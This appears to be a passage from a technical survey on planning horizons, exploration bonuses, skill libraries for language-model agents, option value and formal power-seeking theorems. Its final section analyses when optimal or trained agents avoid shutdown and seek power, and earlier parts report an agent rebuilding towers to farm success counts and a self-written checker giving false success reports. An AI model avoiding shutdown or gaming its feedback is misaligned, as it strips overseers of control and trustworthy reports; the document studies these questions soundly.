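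The results for the discount factor are mixed. Among agents trained on novelty alone, those with γ = 0.999 found more rooms than those with γ = 0.99. When agents were also rewarded for points, raising γ for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the scores, but raising it for the bonus as well made them worse, possibly because bonuses fade as the agent learns, so a forecast of bonuses hundreds of steps ahead is soon out of date. These discount factors correspond to horizons of about 100 and 1,000 steps, neither of which is short.

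Even with these horizons, the bonus didn't produce exploration that depends on a long series of coordinated choices. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To get through the last two doors, the agent has to leave two easier ones closed, although opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for those points, and agents finished the level only occasionally. In *Super Mario Bros.*, crossing one pit takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Pathak and colleagues' agent never saw the other side, so it never received a bonus for anything there.

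### Why safe shaping can't move a one-step agent

A bonus can also change what the agent ends up doing, since the behavior that earns the most reward with the bonus may not be the best for the task. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell identified a form of extra reward that avoids this, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every situation a score φ, the potential, and each step earns an extra

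γφ(new) − φ(old).

Over H steps, the potentials in between cancel and the discounted total is

γᴴφ(last) − φ(first).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as H grows. That leaves −φ(first), which the agent can't influence. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. It can still speed up learning, because the agent gets feedback at every step instead of only at the goal.

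At γ = 0 the extra reward is just −φ(old), which is the same whatever the agent does next, so it can't affect the choice. The same is true of any shaping bonus that is guaranteed to preserve a one-step agent's optimum in every task. If a bonus favored one action over another even slightly, it would reverse the agent's preference in some task where the two actions were close enough in reward.

The designer can get around this by giving up the guarantee. Suppose the agent still counts only one step, but the designer computes the extra reward with a γ of their own. The agent then maximizes

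reward + γφ(new) − φ(old).

If φ is the true long-run value of each situation, this ranks actions exactly as a farsighted planner would, so the one-step agent acts optimally.

The can-collecting robot, for example, earned 0.5 for waiting with a low battery and nothing for recharging, so at γ = 0 it waited forever. At the designer's γ = 0.9, the true values are 13.79 for a full battery and 12.41 for a low one. With these values as φ, the shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 13.79 − 12.41 = 0 for recharging and 0.5 + 0.9 × 12.41 − 12.41 = −0.74 for waiting, so the robot recharges even at γ = 0. But computing these values required solving the whole problem with a long horizon.

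The potential need not be exact. The robot prefers recharging to waiting as long as φ is at least 0.56 higher for a full battery than for a low one, and the true difference is 1.38. A farsighted agent would recharge whatever the potentials, since they can't change its best policy. Agents with shorter horizons depend more on the designer's judgment. By the formula for H steps, bad potentials can lower an agent's return over those steps by at most 2γᴴ times the largest potential. With a largest potential of 10 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 18 for a one-step agent and 0.1 for an agent that counts 50 steps.

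Ordinary potentials depend only on the current situation, so they can't reward an agent for what it has learned. Lidayan and colleagues extend potentials to depend on the agent's whole history. They prove that these extended potentials leave the best learning strategy unchanged, and that no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to do so.

In one test, an agent faces 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10, and the potential is the number of different levers tried so far. At γ = 0.9, pulling a new lever after n others earns a bonus of 0.9(n + 1) − n, while pulling an old one earns 0.9n − n, which is 0.9 less. But the higher count also lowers the reward by 0.1 on every later step, and these reductions have a discounted total of exactly 0.9, which cancels the new lever's advantage. A learner that plans through its own future learning accounts for the later reductions, so the bonus doesn't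 change its choice. An ordinary algorithm tends to count the immediate gain and overlook the reductions. A one-step agent never counts the reductions, so the bonus can change its choice too, as long as the designer doesn't set γ = 0 in the bonus formula.

In the experiment, a standard deep learning agent tried more levers with this bonus than without it, and still settled on the correct one. When Lidayan and colleagues instead rewarded variety in its last ten pulls, the agent kept switching between the correct lever and others to collect more of the bonus.

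### The noisy TV and other distractions

The best-known failure of curiosity bonuses is the *noisy TV*. An agent rewarded for prediction errors finds a screen showing random static. It can never learn to predict the static, so the bonus never fades and the agent keeps watching.

A short horizon makes the distraction worse. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 per step, but only at a place 20 steps away, and watching the screen gives a bonus of b per step. Leaving is better only if b is below γ²⁰. A bonus of 0.15 keeps an agent with γ = 0.9 at the screen forever, while an agent with γ = 0.99 stays only if the bonus is above 0.82.

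The problem also appears without a television. In the random network distillation experiments, the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, to prevent agents from memorizing a sequence of moves. An agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen went back and forth between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. It couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through the door, so it kept earning the bonus. This helps explain its score of 400 in the table. In the study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues note that an agent that controls a source of randomness can reward itself indefinitely without making progress.

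Several curiosity methods were designed to keep agents from being drawn to random noise. Pathak and colleagues used features that leave out whatever the agent's actions don't affect. When they replaced 40 percent of the agent's view with static, it still found the vest every time, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. These features don't help if the agent holds a television's remote control, because its actions then affect the screen. Random network distillation gives the agent a bonus for errors in predicting a fixed function of the current screen. The function involves no chance, so the bonus for watching a television that switches among a few familiar pictures soon fades. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a television with an endless supply of new pictures would still hold the agent's attention.

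Another fix is to reward *learning progress*, the improvement in the agent's predictions, instead of prediction error. Static produces no improvement, so it earns no reward. Work from 2018 and earlier found that measuring learning progress takes a lot of computation for large neural networks. Lidayan and colleagues get a similar effect from potentials. They divide curiosity into the novelty of the current situation, judged by a fixed model, and the best accuracy the agent's predictions have reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching a noisy screen can't keep raising that accuracy. In a small test with eight situations in a row, an agent with a strong ordinary curiosity bonus reliably learned to watch the screen instead of collecting the reward at the far end. An agent whose bonus was converted to potentials found the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus, and kept collecting it.

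A bonus can also outweigh the task when nothing is random. In *Mountain Car*, a standard test problem, a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach a flag. It loses a point for every step it takes. Lidayan and colleagues first rewarded the car for its distance from the lowest point. The car soon climbed higher, but then learned to avoid the flag because reaching it ended the episode and the bonuses. Using distance as an ordinary potential removed the bad incentive but didn't speed up learning. Using a potential based on the car's history, the greatest distance reached so far, removed the bad incentive and sped up learning.

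Agents with a fading bonus can also behave oddly. After collecting all the points they could reliably get, Burda and colleagues' random network distillation agents spent their time jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. These situations are hard to survive, so the agents rarely experienced them, which may be why the bonus for them persisted.

Letting every bonus fade to zero assumes that exploration should eventually stop. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024), in *Exploration Unbound*, describe a case where it shouldn't. A student guesses the digits of π for money, and longer correct sequences earn ever larger prizes while wrong guesses incur ever larger fines. For a problem of this kind, they prove that neither an agent that stops exploring nor one that only explores can be optimal. The result depends on rewards having no upper limit.

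### Bonuses in language-model training

Novelty bonuses for language models have had mixed results so far. In the bandit experiments with Gemma 2, a bonus for trying new arms made the smallest model explore more. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a bonus on a more realistic task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions that it had to answer by searching a small collection of paragraphs. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. In a second training run, the model also earned 0.1 whenever it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved.

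The test used 100 questions that require two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The researchers counted how many questions each model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts. The untrained model solved 77, the model trained with the bonus 78, and the model trained on the task reward alone 81.

The comparison is weak evidence against the bonus, because a memory conflict ended the run with the bonus after 700 of its 1,000 training steps. The run without a bonus had also reached only 78 at step 850, so the difference of three questions may reflect shorter training. Zhai and colleagues call the result indicative and plan to repeat it.

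They also suggest why the bonus might have had little to add. Before any training, the model already produced about 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question, so a lack of variety wasn't holding it back. After training on the task reward alone, its successful attempts differed from the untrained model's habits more in how it reasoned about the paragraphs than in what it searched for, and a bonus for unusual searches doesn't reward better use of the results.

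DialogGRPO's immediate reward for obtaining missing facts was more selective. But rewarding relevant information requires someone to know in advance what is relevant. The researchers knew this because they had removed the facts themselves.

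## Tools and skills that pay off after the current task

Suppose an agent can spend 6 steps writing a tool, such as a script that fills in a form, and the tool saves 2 steps each time the agent uses it. After n uses, the agent has saved a net 2n − 6 steps, so it breaks even on the third use. If each task needs the tool once, an agent scored on one task at a time never writes it. Over a hundred tasks, writing it would have saved a net 194 steps.

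An agent that discounts future tasks by a factor of γ per task values the savings at 2/(1 − γ), so it writes the tool if γ is above 2/3. Even at γ = 0, it writes the tool if a single task needs it four times. An agent that writes helper functions during a long task may therefore be optimizing for that task alone.

### The costs of keeping a tool

A stored tool also has running costs. The agent has to search its library, repair tools when its surroundings change, and sometimes recover from using the wrong one. Suppose the agent uses the tool in a share f of later tasks, and a share w of those uses are mistakes that each waste 4 steps. The average gain per task is then

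f × [2(1 − w) − 4w] − upkeep,

where upkeep covers searching and repairs. Suppose the agent uses the tool in half of its tasks and upkeep takes 0.3 steps per task. If one use in ten is a mistake, the tool gains 0.4 steps per task and takes 15 tasks to repay its cost. If one use in five is a mistake, it takes 60. If one in four is, the tool loses a little on every task, and no horizon is long enough to justify it. An agent that builds no tools may therefore be making the right choice.

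Finding the right skill becomes harder as a library grows. In *SkillRet*, Kang, Cho and Kim (2026) collected about 16,000 skills that developers had published for language-model agents. Standard search models often failed to find the right skill for a request. The median skill was a document of roughly 1,600 tokens, so an agent that loads five skills of that length reads about 8,000 tokens before it starts work. Retrieving skills can still be worthwhile. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it cut costs by 10 percent and left the success rate about the same.

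### Libraries that the surrounding program maintains

Voyager, a 2023 system that played Minecraft, had the language model GPT-4 write a short program for each task. When a program worked, Voyager's software saved it in a library with a description and offered it to GPT-4 again when a similar task came up. Zhang (2026) points out in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of research on agents' skills, that Voyager's developers also tested whether the library was useful in a new Minecraft world.

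*Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, also from 2023, divided the work between two models. An expensive model wrote a Python function from a few example problems, and a cheaper model used the function on later problems of the same kind. This spread the cost of the expensive model over many problems.

In both systems, the designers decided in advance that tools were worth keeping and wrote software to store the ones that passed a check. The model only had to do its current task in a form the software could store, and its own objective didn't need to favor saving anything. A system like this can accumulate skills even if the model has a one-task horizon, so the system's success doesn't show that the model would choose to invest in tools itself.

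### Rewarding a skill when a later task uses it

Training can instead give the agent a reason to write reusable tools. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this called SAGE. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Spotify and the payment service Venmo. Its 750 tasks come in groups of three similar tasks. In one group, the first task is to message the user's parents and siblings who have no Venmo account, and the second is to send a similar message to siblings and roommates.

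SAGE trains an agent on pairs of tasks from the same group. The agent starts the first task with an empty function library. It usually writes a function that combines several commands, such as looking up a password and logging in, and calls that function instead of sending the commands to the apps one at a time. If the function runs without an error, it goes into the library, and the agent can call it again in the second task.

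The agent attempts each pair eight times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that earned above-average reward. SAGE compares rewards separately for each task in the pair. A choice in the first task therefore gets credit for its effect on the second only if the first task's reward depends partly on what happens in the second.

The basic reward for a task is the share of its automatic checks that the agent passes, from 0 to 1. SAGE adds 1 to the second task's reward if the agent completes that task using a function from the first. In that case, it also adds 1 to the first task's reward if the agent completed the first task.

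Wang and colleagues compared this skill reward with two alternatives. The outcome-only reward has no bonus. The chain-based reward adds 1 to the reward for each task if the agent completes both, whether or not it reuses anything. The table shows the reward an agent earns for completing the first task.

| Result of the second task | Outcome-only | Chain-based | Skill reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with a function from the first task | 1 | 2 | 2 |
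| Completed without one | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Failed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the outcome-only reward, the horizon ends with the current task. The agent gets no extra reward for writing a reusable function, although it can still learn to use functions already in its library. The chain-based reward extends the horizon to the second task, but the agent gets the same reward for succeeding there whether or not the first task's functions helped. The skill reward has the same two-task horizon, but the agent gets it only when it reuses one of those functions.

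After training, each agent worked through new groups of three tasks and could use skills it had written earlier in the same group. The agent trained with the skill reward completed all three tasks in 60.7 percent of groups, compared with 56.6 percent for the agent trained with the chain-based reward and 55.4 percent for the agent trained with the outcome-only reward.

Extending the horizon without checking for reuse made little difference. The gap of 1.2 points is smaller than the variation between test runs, and the agent with the chain-based reward completed fewer individual tasks (67.9 percent compared with 69.8) and used skills less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent rarely reused functions early in training, so the chain-based bonus mostly rewarded and reinforced solving tasks without them.

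The advantage of the skill reward isn't purely an effect of the horizon either. Completing the second task earns 1 without a stored function and 2 with one, so even an agent with a one-task horizon would learn to use its library. A version that rewarded only the writing of skills would have separated the effect of foresight from that of this immediate reward, but the experiment didn't include one. The figures also come from repeated tests of one trained agent per reward, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

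When the researchers emptied the trained agent's library of stored skills, its completion rate for individual tasks fell slightly, from 72.0 to 71.4 percent. But the agent completed all three tasks in only 54.8 percent of groups, and it took 16.0 steps per task instead of 12.1.

The paper also reports that SAGE generates 59 percent fewer tokens than ordinary reinforcement learning without a library, but the library doesn't explain that reduction. Before SAGE's training began, the model had learned from 1,129 worked examples by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent that learned from the same examples but then trained and worked without a library generated even fewer tokens, 1,284 per task compared with SAGE's 1,475.

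Training on three tasks in a row extends the horizon further, but it worked less well than training on pairs. The agent completed 54.8 percent of groups and generated 75 percent more tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because the agent writes most of the relevant skills in the first task, so the later tasks mainly reward using them. Another possible reason they give is that the eight attempts have built up different libraries by the third task, which makes comparisons between the attempts less informative.

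The benefit was also smaller when the agent had to search for skills. In the main tests, the library contained only skills from the same group of tasks, and the agent completed 60.7 percent of groups. When it had to find skills by matching them to its instructions, it completed 56.0 percent. Taking the skills from the most similar earlier task worked almost as well as having the right library, but tasks in the same AppWorld group have very similar wording, which makes them unusually easy to match.

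### Telling skills apart from extra attempts

A rising success rate doesn't prove that an agent's library is useful, because the agent may be making more attempts. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a robotics benchmark that separates the effect of the library from the effect of extra attempts. Language models write programs to control robot arms, and after each task the benchmark's software saves code and written notes from the best program. As with Voyager, the model doesn't decide whether to have a library.

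RoboLab, the hardest part of the benchmark, has 105 simulated tasks on cluttered tables. Each model had two hours per task and worked under three conditions: a single session with a library inherited from earlier tasks, a single session without a library, and three separate 40-minute attempts without a library, of which the best counted. A separate judge tested the finished programs on starting positions the model had not seen. The table gives the success rates in percent.

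| Model | Best of three short attempts | One session, no library | One session with library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48.5 | 46.9 | 42.4 |
| Kimi-k3 | 6.4 | 30.1 | 51.9 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 21.1 | 18.3 | 20.3 |

The library accounts for 21.8 points of Kimi-k3's 45.5-point gain over three short attempts. The other 23.7 points come from working in one long session, because the model seldom submitted a program within 40 minutes.

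Across five models and five sets of tasks, the library helped most when a model was moderately successful without it. It added 12 points on average when the model's success rate without it was between 30 and 80 percent, 3 points when the rate was lower and 0.9 when it was higher. Weak models wrote little worth saving and rarely reused what they saved, while strong models had little room to improve.

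The library's effect on Kimi-k3 changed greatly over the RoboLab sequence, which the model's average doesn't show. Kimi-k3 did 26 points worse with the library than without it in the first seven steps, but 24 to 35 points better from step 28 on. Evaluators who stopped early would have concluded that the library was harmful, and an agent with a short horizon would have had reason to abandon it.

Kimi-k3 started with a library of skills from three earlier sets of tasks in a different simulator, and some of them may not have suited the new simulator. Wang and colleagues link the later gains to the general routines it accumulated, such as turning the gripper to line up with an object.

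GPT-5.6-sol did worse with its own library than with none, but much better with libraries from other models. Its success rate was 60.6 percent with one of Opus's and 55.7 percent with one of Kimi-k3's. GPT-5.6-sol's own library contained mostly recipes for locating objects. In the failures the researchers inspected, it kept adjusting measurements from earlier tasks even after those measurements had failed in a new scene. A longer horizon would give a model a reason to write skills for later tasks, but the model would still have to identify which skills will be useful.

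Final programs imported only 16 to 21 percent of the code modules that a model saved over a series of tasks, and the most popular tenth of skills accounted for 40 to 68 percent of all uses. In the calculation at the start of this section, a tool made up for the effort of building it after 3 uses. If only one tool in five is ever reused, that tool has to make up for the effort of building all five, which takes 15 uses. A few skills were used well over 15 times. One routine for gripping a bowl by its rim, written because the bowl was wider than the gripper, appeared in 66 later programs.

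Counts of imported code leave out skills that a model reads and adapts without importing them. On one set of 160 tasks, DeepSeek-v4-flash imported library code in only about a third of its programs, yet its success rate was 18 points higher with the library than without it.

The library also preserved mistakes. In a test where models had to practice without a judge, Opus wrote a program in one run to check whether an object was in the right place. The checker reported success in 699 later trials, and 91 percent of those reports were wrong. The agent usually stopped trying once the checker reported success, and it saved the false result in its notes, which every later session inherited. That run scored 4.6 percent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 percent for two runs with the same setup but without that checker.

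### Skills that are too specific to reuse

Whether a skill transfers depends partly on how much of a task it covers. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy et al., 2026) tested 11 models on tasks involving apps, office documents and data analysis. In one condition, the agent's software saved one skill from each whole task. In another, the agent divided its work into subtasks, and the software saved one skill from each subtask. The researchers compared each kind of agent with the same agent without skills.

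Skills from whole tasks lowered the average success rate by 1.2 points when stored as text and 4.1 points when stored as code. Skills from subtasks raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 points as code. Results varied by model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest on AppWorld, fit the pattern. Its success rate there fell from 68.1 to 52.3 percent with code skills from whole tasks and rose from 68.3 to 77.5 percent with code skills from subtasks.

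A skill that covers an entire task includes details that the next task may not share, whereas a skill for logging in or finding a contact can be useful in many tasks. But a skill can also be too general to help with any task. Feng and colleagues scored each skill on how closely it matched real tasks and on how evenly its relevance was spread across them. The product of the two scores predicted success, though neither score did alone.

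The strongest evidence against reuse comes from mathematics. LEGO-Prover translates written proofs into a form that a computer can check. While one part works on proofs, another writes and improves small supporting results, called lemmas, for a shared library. Its developers reported that the growing library helped it solve more problems. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, checked whether the system reused the lemmas.

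In Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' largest test, which used GPT-4o mini, LEGO-Prover completed 189 proofs. Thirteen contained an exact copy of a lemma from the library, but no lemma was copied into more than one proof. LEGO-Prover's developers had suggested that lemmas might instead serve as examples for the model to adapt. The researchers tested this by measuring how much of each lemma's text reappeared in the proofs. Lemmas the model had been shown reappeared in a single proof more often than other library lemmas, but they were no more likely to reappear in two.

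LEGO-Prover also used about six times as much computing per attempt as a simpler system without a library, and 14 times as much with the model o3-mini. Using GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3 percent and the simpler system 23.1 percent when both made 50 attempts per problem. When both used the same amount of computing, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8 percent, and its advantage almost disappeared. With GPT-4o mini, it solved fewer problems than the simpler system even when both made the same number of attempts.

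As Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out, a library reduces total computation only if reusing its tools saves more than creating and selecting them takes. LEGO-Prover used computation to create lemmas and saved none by reusing them. This result covers one system and models that are now old, and the newer models in SEAR clearly did reuse some of their skills. Still, the LEGO-Prover result shows that requiring an agent to build a library doesn't guarantee that the agent will reuse anything in it.

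SkillsBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks, compares agents without skills to agents given skills prepared for the tasks. According to Zhang, the prepared skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent across 18 combinations of model and software. In the three combinations where agents wrote their own skills, they did worse than with no skills. The people who prepared the skills knew which tasks the agents would face, so the results don't show that general-purpose skills would have helped as much.

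Large libraries can also crowd out useful skills. Zhang describes an experiment that began with small sets of SkillsBench skills, each of which had raised the success rate by at least 4 points. Expanding the library to 202 skills lowered the success rate by 21 points. Part of this drop may be chance, because the skills that look best in one set of trials tend to do less well in the next. It is unclear from the experiment's report whether the researchers used separate trials to select the skills.

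Zhang's review also explains that studies of skills can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other because they measure different things. In one experiment with web-browsing agents, the benefit of skills and similar additions often vanished when the researchers let the plain agent take 15 steps instead of 10. That comparison is useful to someone with a fixed budget, who needs to know whether extra steps would be a better use of it, while someone deciding whether to switch on a skill library needs to know its total effect, including the extra computing.

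Comparing only the runs in which an agent used a skill with runs that lacked it can badly misstate the skill's effect. Suppose a skill has no effect, each run has a 50 percent chance of success, and the agent happens to use the skill only in runs that are going to succeed. Those runs succeed 100 percent of the time, while separate runs of the same tasks without the skill succeed 50 percent of the time, so the skill appears to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points. SEAR avoids this error by comparing whole sessions with and without a library, which includes the runs in which the agent ignored its library.

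### Paying for each tool

A designer who already knows which tools an agent will need can reward the agent for making them. In Minecraft, for example, a player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. The MineRL competition, which began in 2019, gave agents points the first time they obtained each item on this path. A wooden pickaxe earned 8 points, a stone pickaxe 32, an iron pickaxe 256 and a diamond 1,024.

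Rewarding an agent for each milestone on the way to a diamond in Minecraft shortens the horizon it needs. A diamond can take many thousands of steps, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 5 percent of its value. With milestone rewards, the agent has to look ahead only as far as the next item. DreamerV3, a learning program from 2023, received one point for each of 12 milestones and learned to find diamonds without any examples from human players. An agent with γ = 0 would still fail, since even the first log takes several steps to collect.

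Unlike potential-based shaping, milestone rewards can change which behavior earns the most reward. They also reward the agent for getting a tool whether or not it ever uses it. In MineRL, an agent that makes every tool but never finds a diamond still collects 547 of the 1,571 points. SAGE's bonus is more selective because the agent earns it only when a skill contributes to a later success, but this requires training the agent on more than one task at a time.

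Rewarding each item only once also matters, since an agent could otherwise keep making the same easy tool. One of SEAR's experiments with physical robots shows what can happen when progress counts again after every setback. The goal was to build the tallest possible tower of wooden cubes, but the feedback counted a placement as a success whenever it made the tower taller. Claude Fable 5.1 built a tower of about eight cubes in its third hour. For most of the remaining nine hours, it built towers of five or six cubes, knocked them down and started again, and each new cube that stayed in place counted as another success. Wang, Li and colleagues caution that this pattern doesn't prove that the feedback caused the rebuilding.

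## Keeping options open

Agents gain options by building tools and lose them by doing things they can't undo. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until the agent knows more. It differs from the value of information, because information helps only if the choice is still open when it arrives. For example, learning that a rare species lived in a forest doesn't help a landowner who has already cleared it.

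### A choice that can't be undone

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, brought this idea into environmental economics. Suppose an owner can develop a site now for a payoff of 10. Waiting pays nothing now, but the owner then learns whether preserving the site is worth 18 or 0, which are equally likely. Developing at that point still pays 8. An owner who waits will preserve the site after good news and develop it after bad news, so waiting is worth

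0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 8 = 13.

If the owner had to commit to the later choice in advance, the best plan would be to preserve the site whatever the news, and that plan is worth 9. The difference of 4 is the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

An owner with a one-period horizon compares 10 with 0 and develops at once. A farsighted owner who plans with fixed beliefs also develops, because 10 is more than 9. A bonus of 4 for waiting, equal to the quasi-option value, would correct the farsighted owner's choice. The one-period owner would need a bonus of more than 10, because that owner ignores both the ordinary later benefits and the benefit of learning. If an owner plans correctly but discounts later payoffs by a factor γ, waiting is better when 13γ is more than 10, which means γ above about 0.77.

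Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that this quantity also differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the example, an owner who expected no news would develop for 10 instead of waiting for 9. The prospect of news therefore raises the best available payoff from 10 to 13, a gain of only 3.

### When waiting is the mistake

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can invest whenever it likes holds something like a financial option, which is a right to buy without an obligation to. Investing uses up the option, so a positive expected profit isn't enough to justify investing today. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how this *real-options* approach relates to the earlier one. Traeger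 (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the two option values differ. The quasi-option value is how much learning adds to the value of waiting. Dixit and Pindyck's value is how much the freedom to wait and learn adds to the value of the best now-or-never choice. At the site, this is 13 − 10 = 3.

In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal odds. Investing now has an expected profit of 1. A firm that waits one period learns the return first and invests only if it is 4, making a profit of 3 half the time. Waiting is worth 1.5γ, which is more than 1 if γ is above 2/3. Below that, the firm should invest at once, even though it would learn something useful by waiting.

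Waiting is also a mistake if the news is unlikely to change the decision. If the project has a 90 percent chance of success, investing now is worth 2.6 and waiting is worth 2.7γ, so the firm should wait only if γ is above 0.96. If no news is coming, delay just postpones the profit. Delay can also have irreversible effects. A government that postpones limits on a pollutant keeps the option of not buying expensive equipment, but it may lose an ecosystem.

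A firm with a one-period horizon never invests if the returns start only after the period in which it pays. It would refuse even after learning that the return was 4, so its refusal only looks like caution. A short horizon makes agents too quick to take irreversible actions with immediate benefits and too slow to take those with later benefits.

### Empowerment

To calculate an option's value, a designer needs to forecast what the agent will learn and what each outcome will be worth. *Empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its later states, requires neither forecast. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as a measure of the options that are available and visible to an organism. The usual definition is

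empowerment = max I(A; S′).

Here A is the agent's next n actions and S′ is the state that follows them. I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions.

If actions have deterministic outcomes, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n actions. A robot on an open grid that can stay put or step in four directions can reach five squares with one action, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three squares, which gives 1.6 bits. After a permanent shutdown it can reach only one state, which gives 0 bits.

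Designers can reward an agent for reaching states where its empowerment is high. According to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), in a deterministic world such an agent goes to the state from which it can reach the most future states within a preset number of actions, n. This number acts as a horizon set by the designer, so even an agent with γ = 0 will prefer a next state that leaves more possibilities n actions later. Calculating empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes, so programs usually approximate it.

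A noisy TV doesn't increase an agent's empowerment, because the agent can't control the static. But *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent seeking empowerment might stay in a small area where it can switch between many states.

Empowerment also doesn't measure what the options are worth. At the building site, waiting leaves two possible later states and developing leaves one, so waiting has 1 bit more empowerment. A large enough payment per bit would make the one-period owner wait. But the owner would receive the same payment even if no news were coming, in which case waiting is worth only 9, or if preservation were certain to be worthless.

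### Why most goals favor open options

An agent may keep its options open without any bonus for doing so, because they help with whatever goal it has. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed a formal theory of this tendency in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent in a fully observable environment with a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows the best possible policy for that function. They ask which actions are best under most reward functions.

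Suppose an agent can shut down permanently, or stay on for one step and then settle permanently in any of k other states. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The expected reward of the best of k states is k/(k+1), and the probability that staying on is optimal works out to

(1 − γ)/2 + γk/(k + 1).

At γ = 0, only the next state counts, so staying on is the better choice for half of all reward functions. With nine final states, the proportion rises to 70 percent at γ = 0.5 and 90 percent at γ = 0.99.

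Their theorems don't require rewards to be uniformly distributed. If an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1, and its reward function makes shutdown best, then swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of the other final states makes staying on best. So for every arrangement of rewards that favors shutdown, at least one favors staying on, and usually more do. For lower values of γ, the theorems require a stricter symmetry, in which the possibilities that follow one action include a step-for-step copy of those that follow the other.

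Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve different goals:

power(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

V is the highest discounted reward the agent can get from state s, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3.

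The action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

### From most goals to trained agents

Turner and colleagues caution that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. In many real tasks, the agent can't observe everything, learned policies are rarely optimal, and designers try to choose good rewards instead of drawing them at random. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that are slightly worse than optimal.

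Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. Under some further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. The result depends on the agent having such a goal, which training on rewards doesn't guarantee.

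In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how a real agent will behave. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make Thorstad a robber, but Thorstad's upbringing made the actual values far more likely than the swapped ones. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions increases the number of arrangements that favor crime but hardly increases the chance that Thorstad will commit one. Training similarly makes some goals much more likely than others.

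Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland contains 99 final states and there are nine outside it, the best final state is in Dreamland for 92 percent of reward functions, when rewards are independent and γ is close to 1. If the theorem predicts behavior, designers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But if a capable agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, the number of states is a poor guide to its choices, including whether to avoid shutdown. Thorstad adds that even an agent that does avoid shutdown need not seek enough power to disempower humanity.

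These objections show that the theorems don't establish how likely a trained agent is to seek power, but they don't show that the likelihood is low. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. Whatever its goals, a rational agent never does worse by choosing an option that keeps open everything the alternative would allow. Survival and free information roughly fit, but most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

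Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one and make the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. If three outcomes have a value of 1 to the agent and the fourth has a value of 0, ruling out the bad one gives an expected value of 1, while boosting a good one gives 5/6. If only one outcome has a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0, ruling out a bad one gives 1/3, while boosting the good one gives 1/2. We therefore can't say which choice gives the agent more power without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney expects predictions to be better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal.

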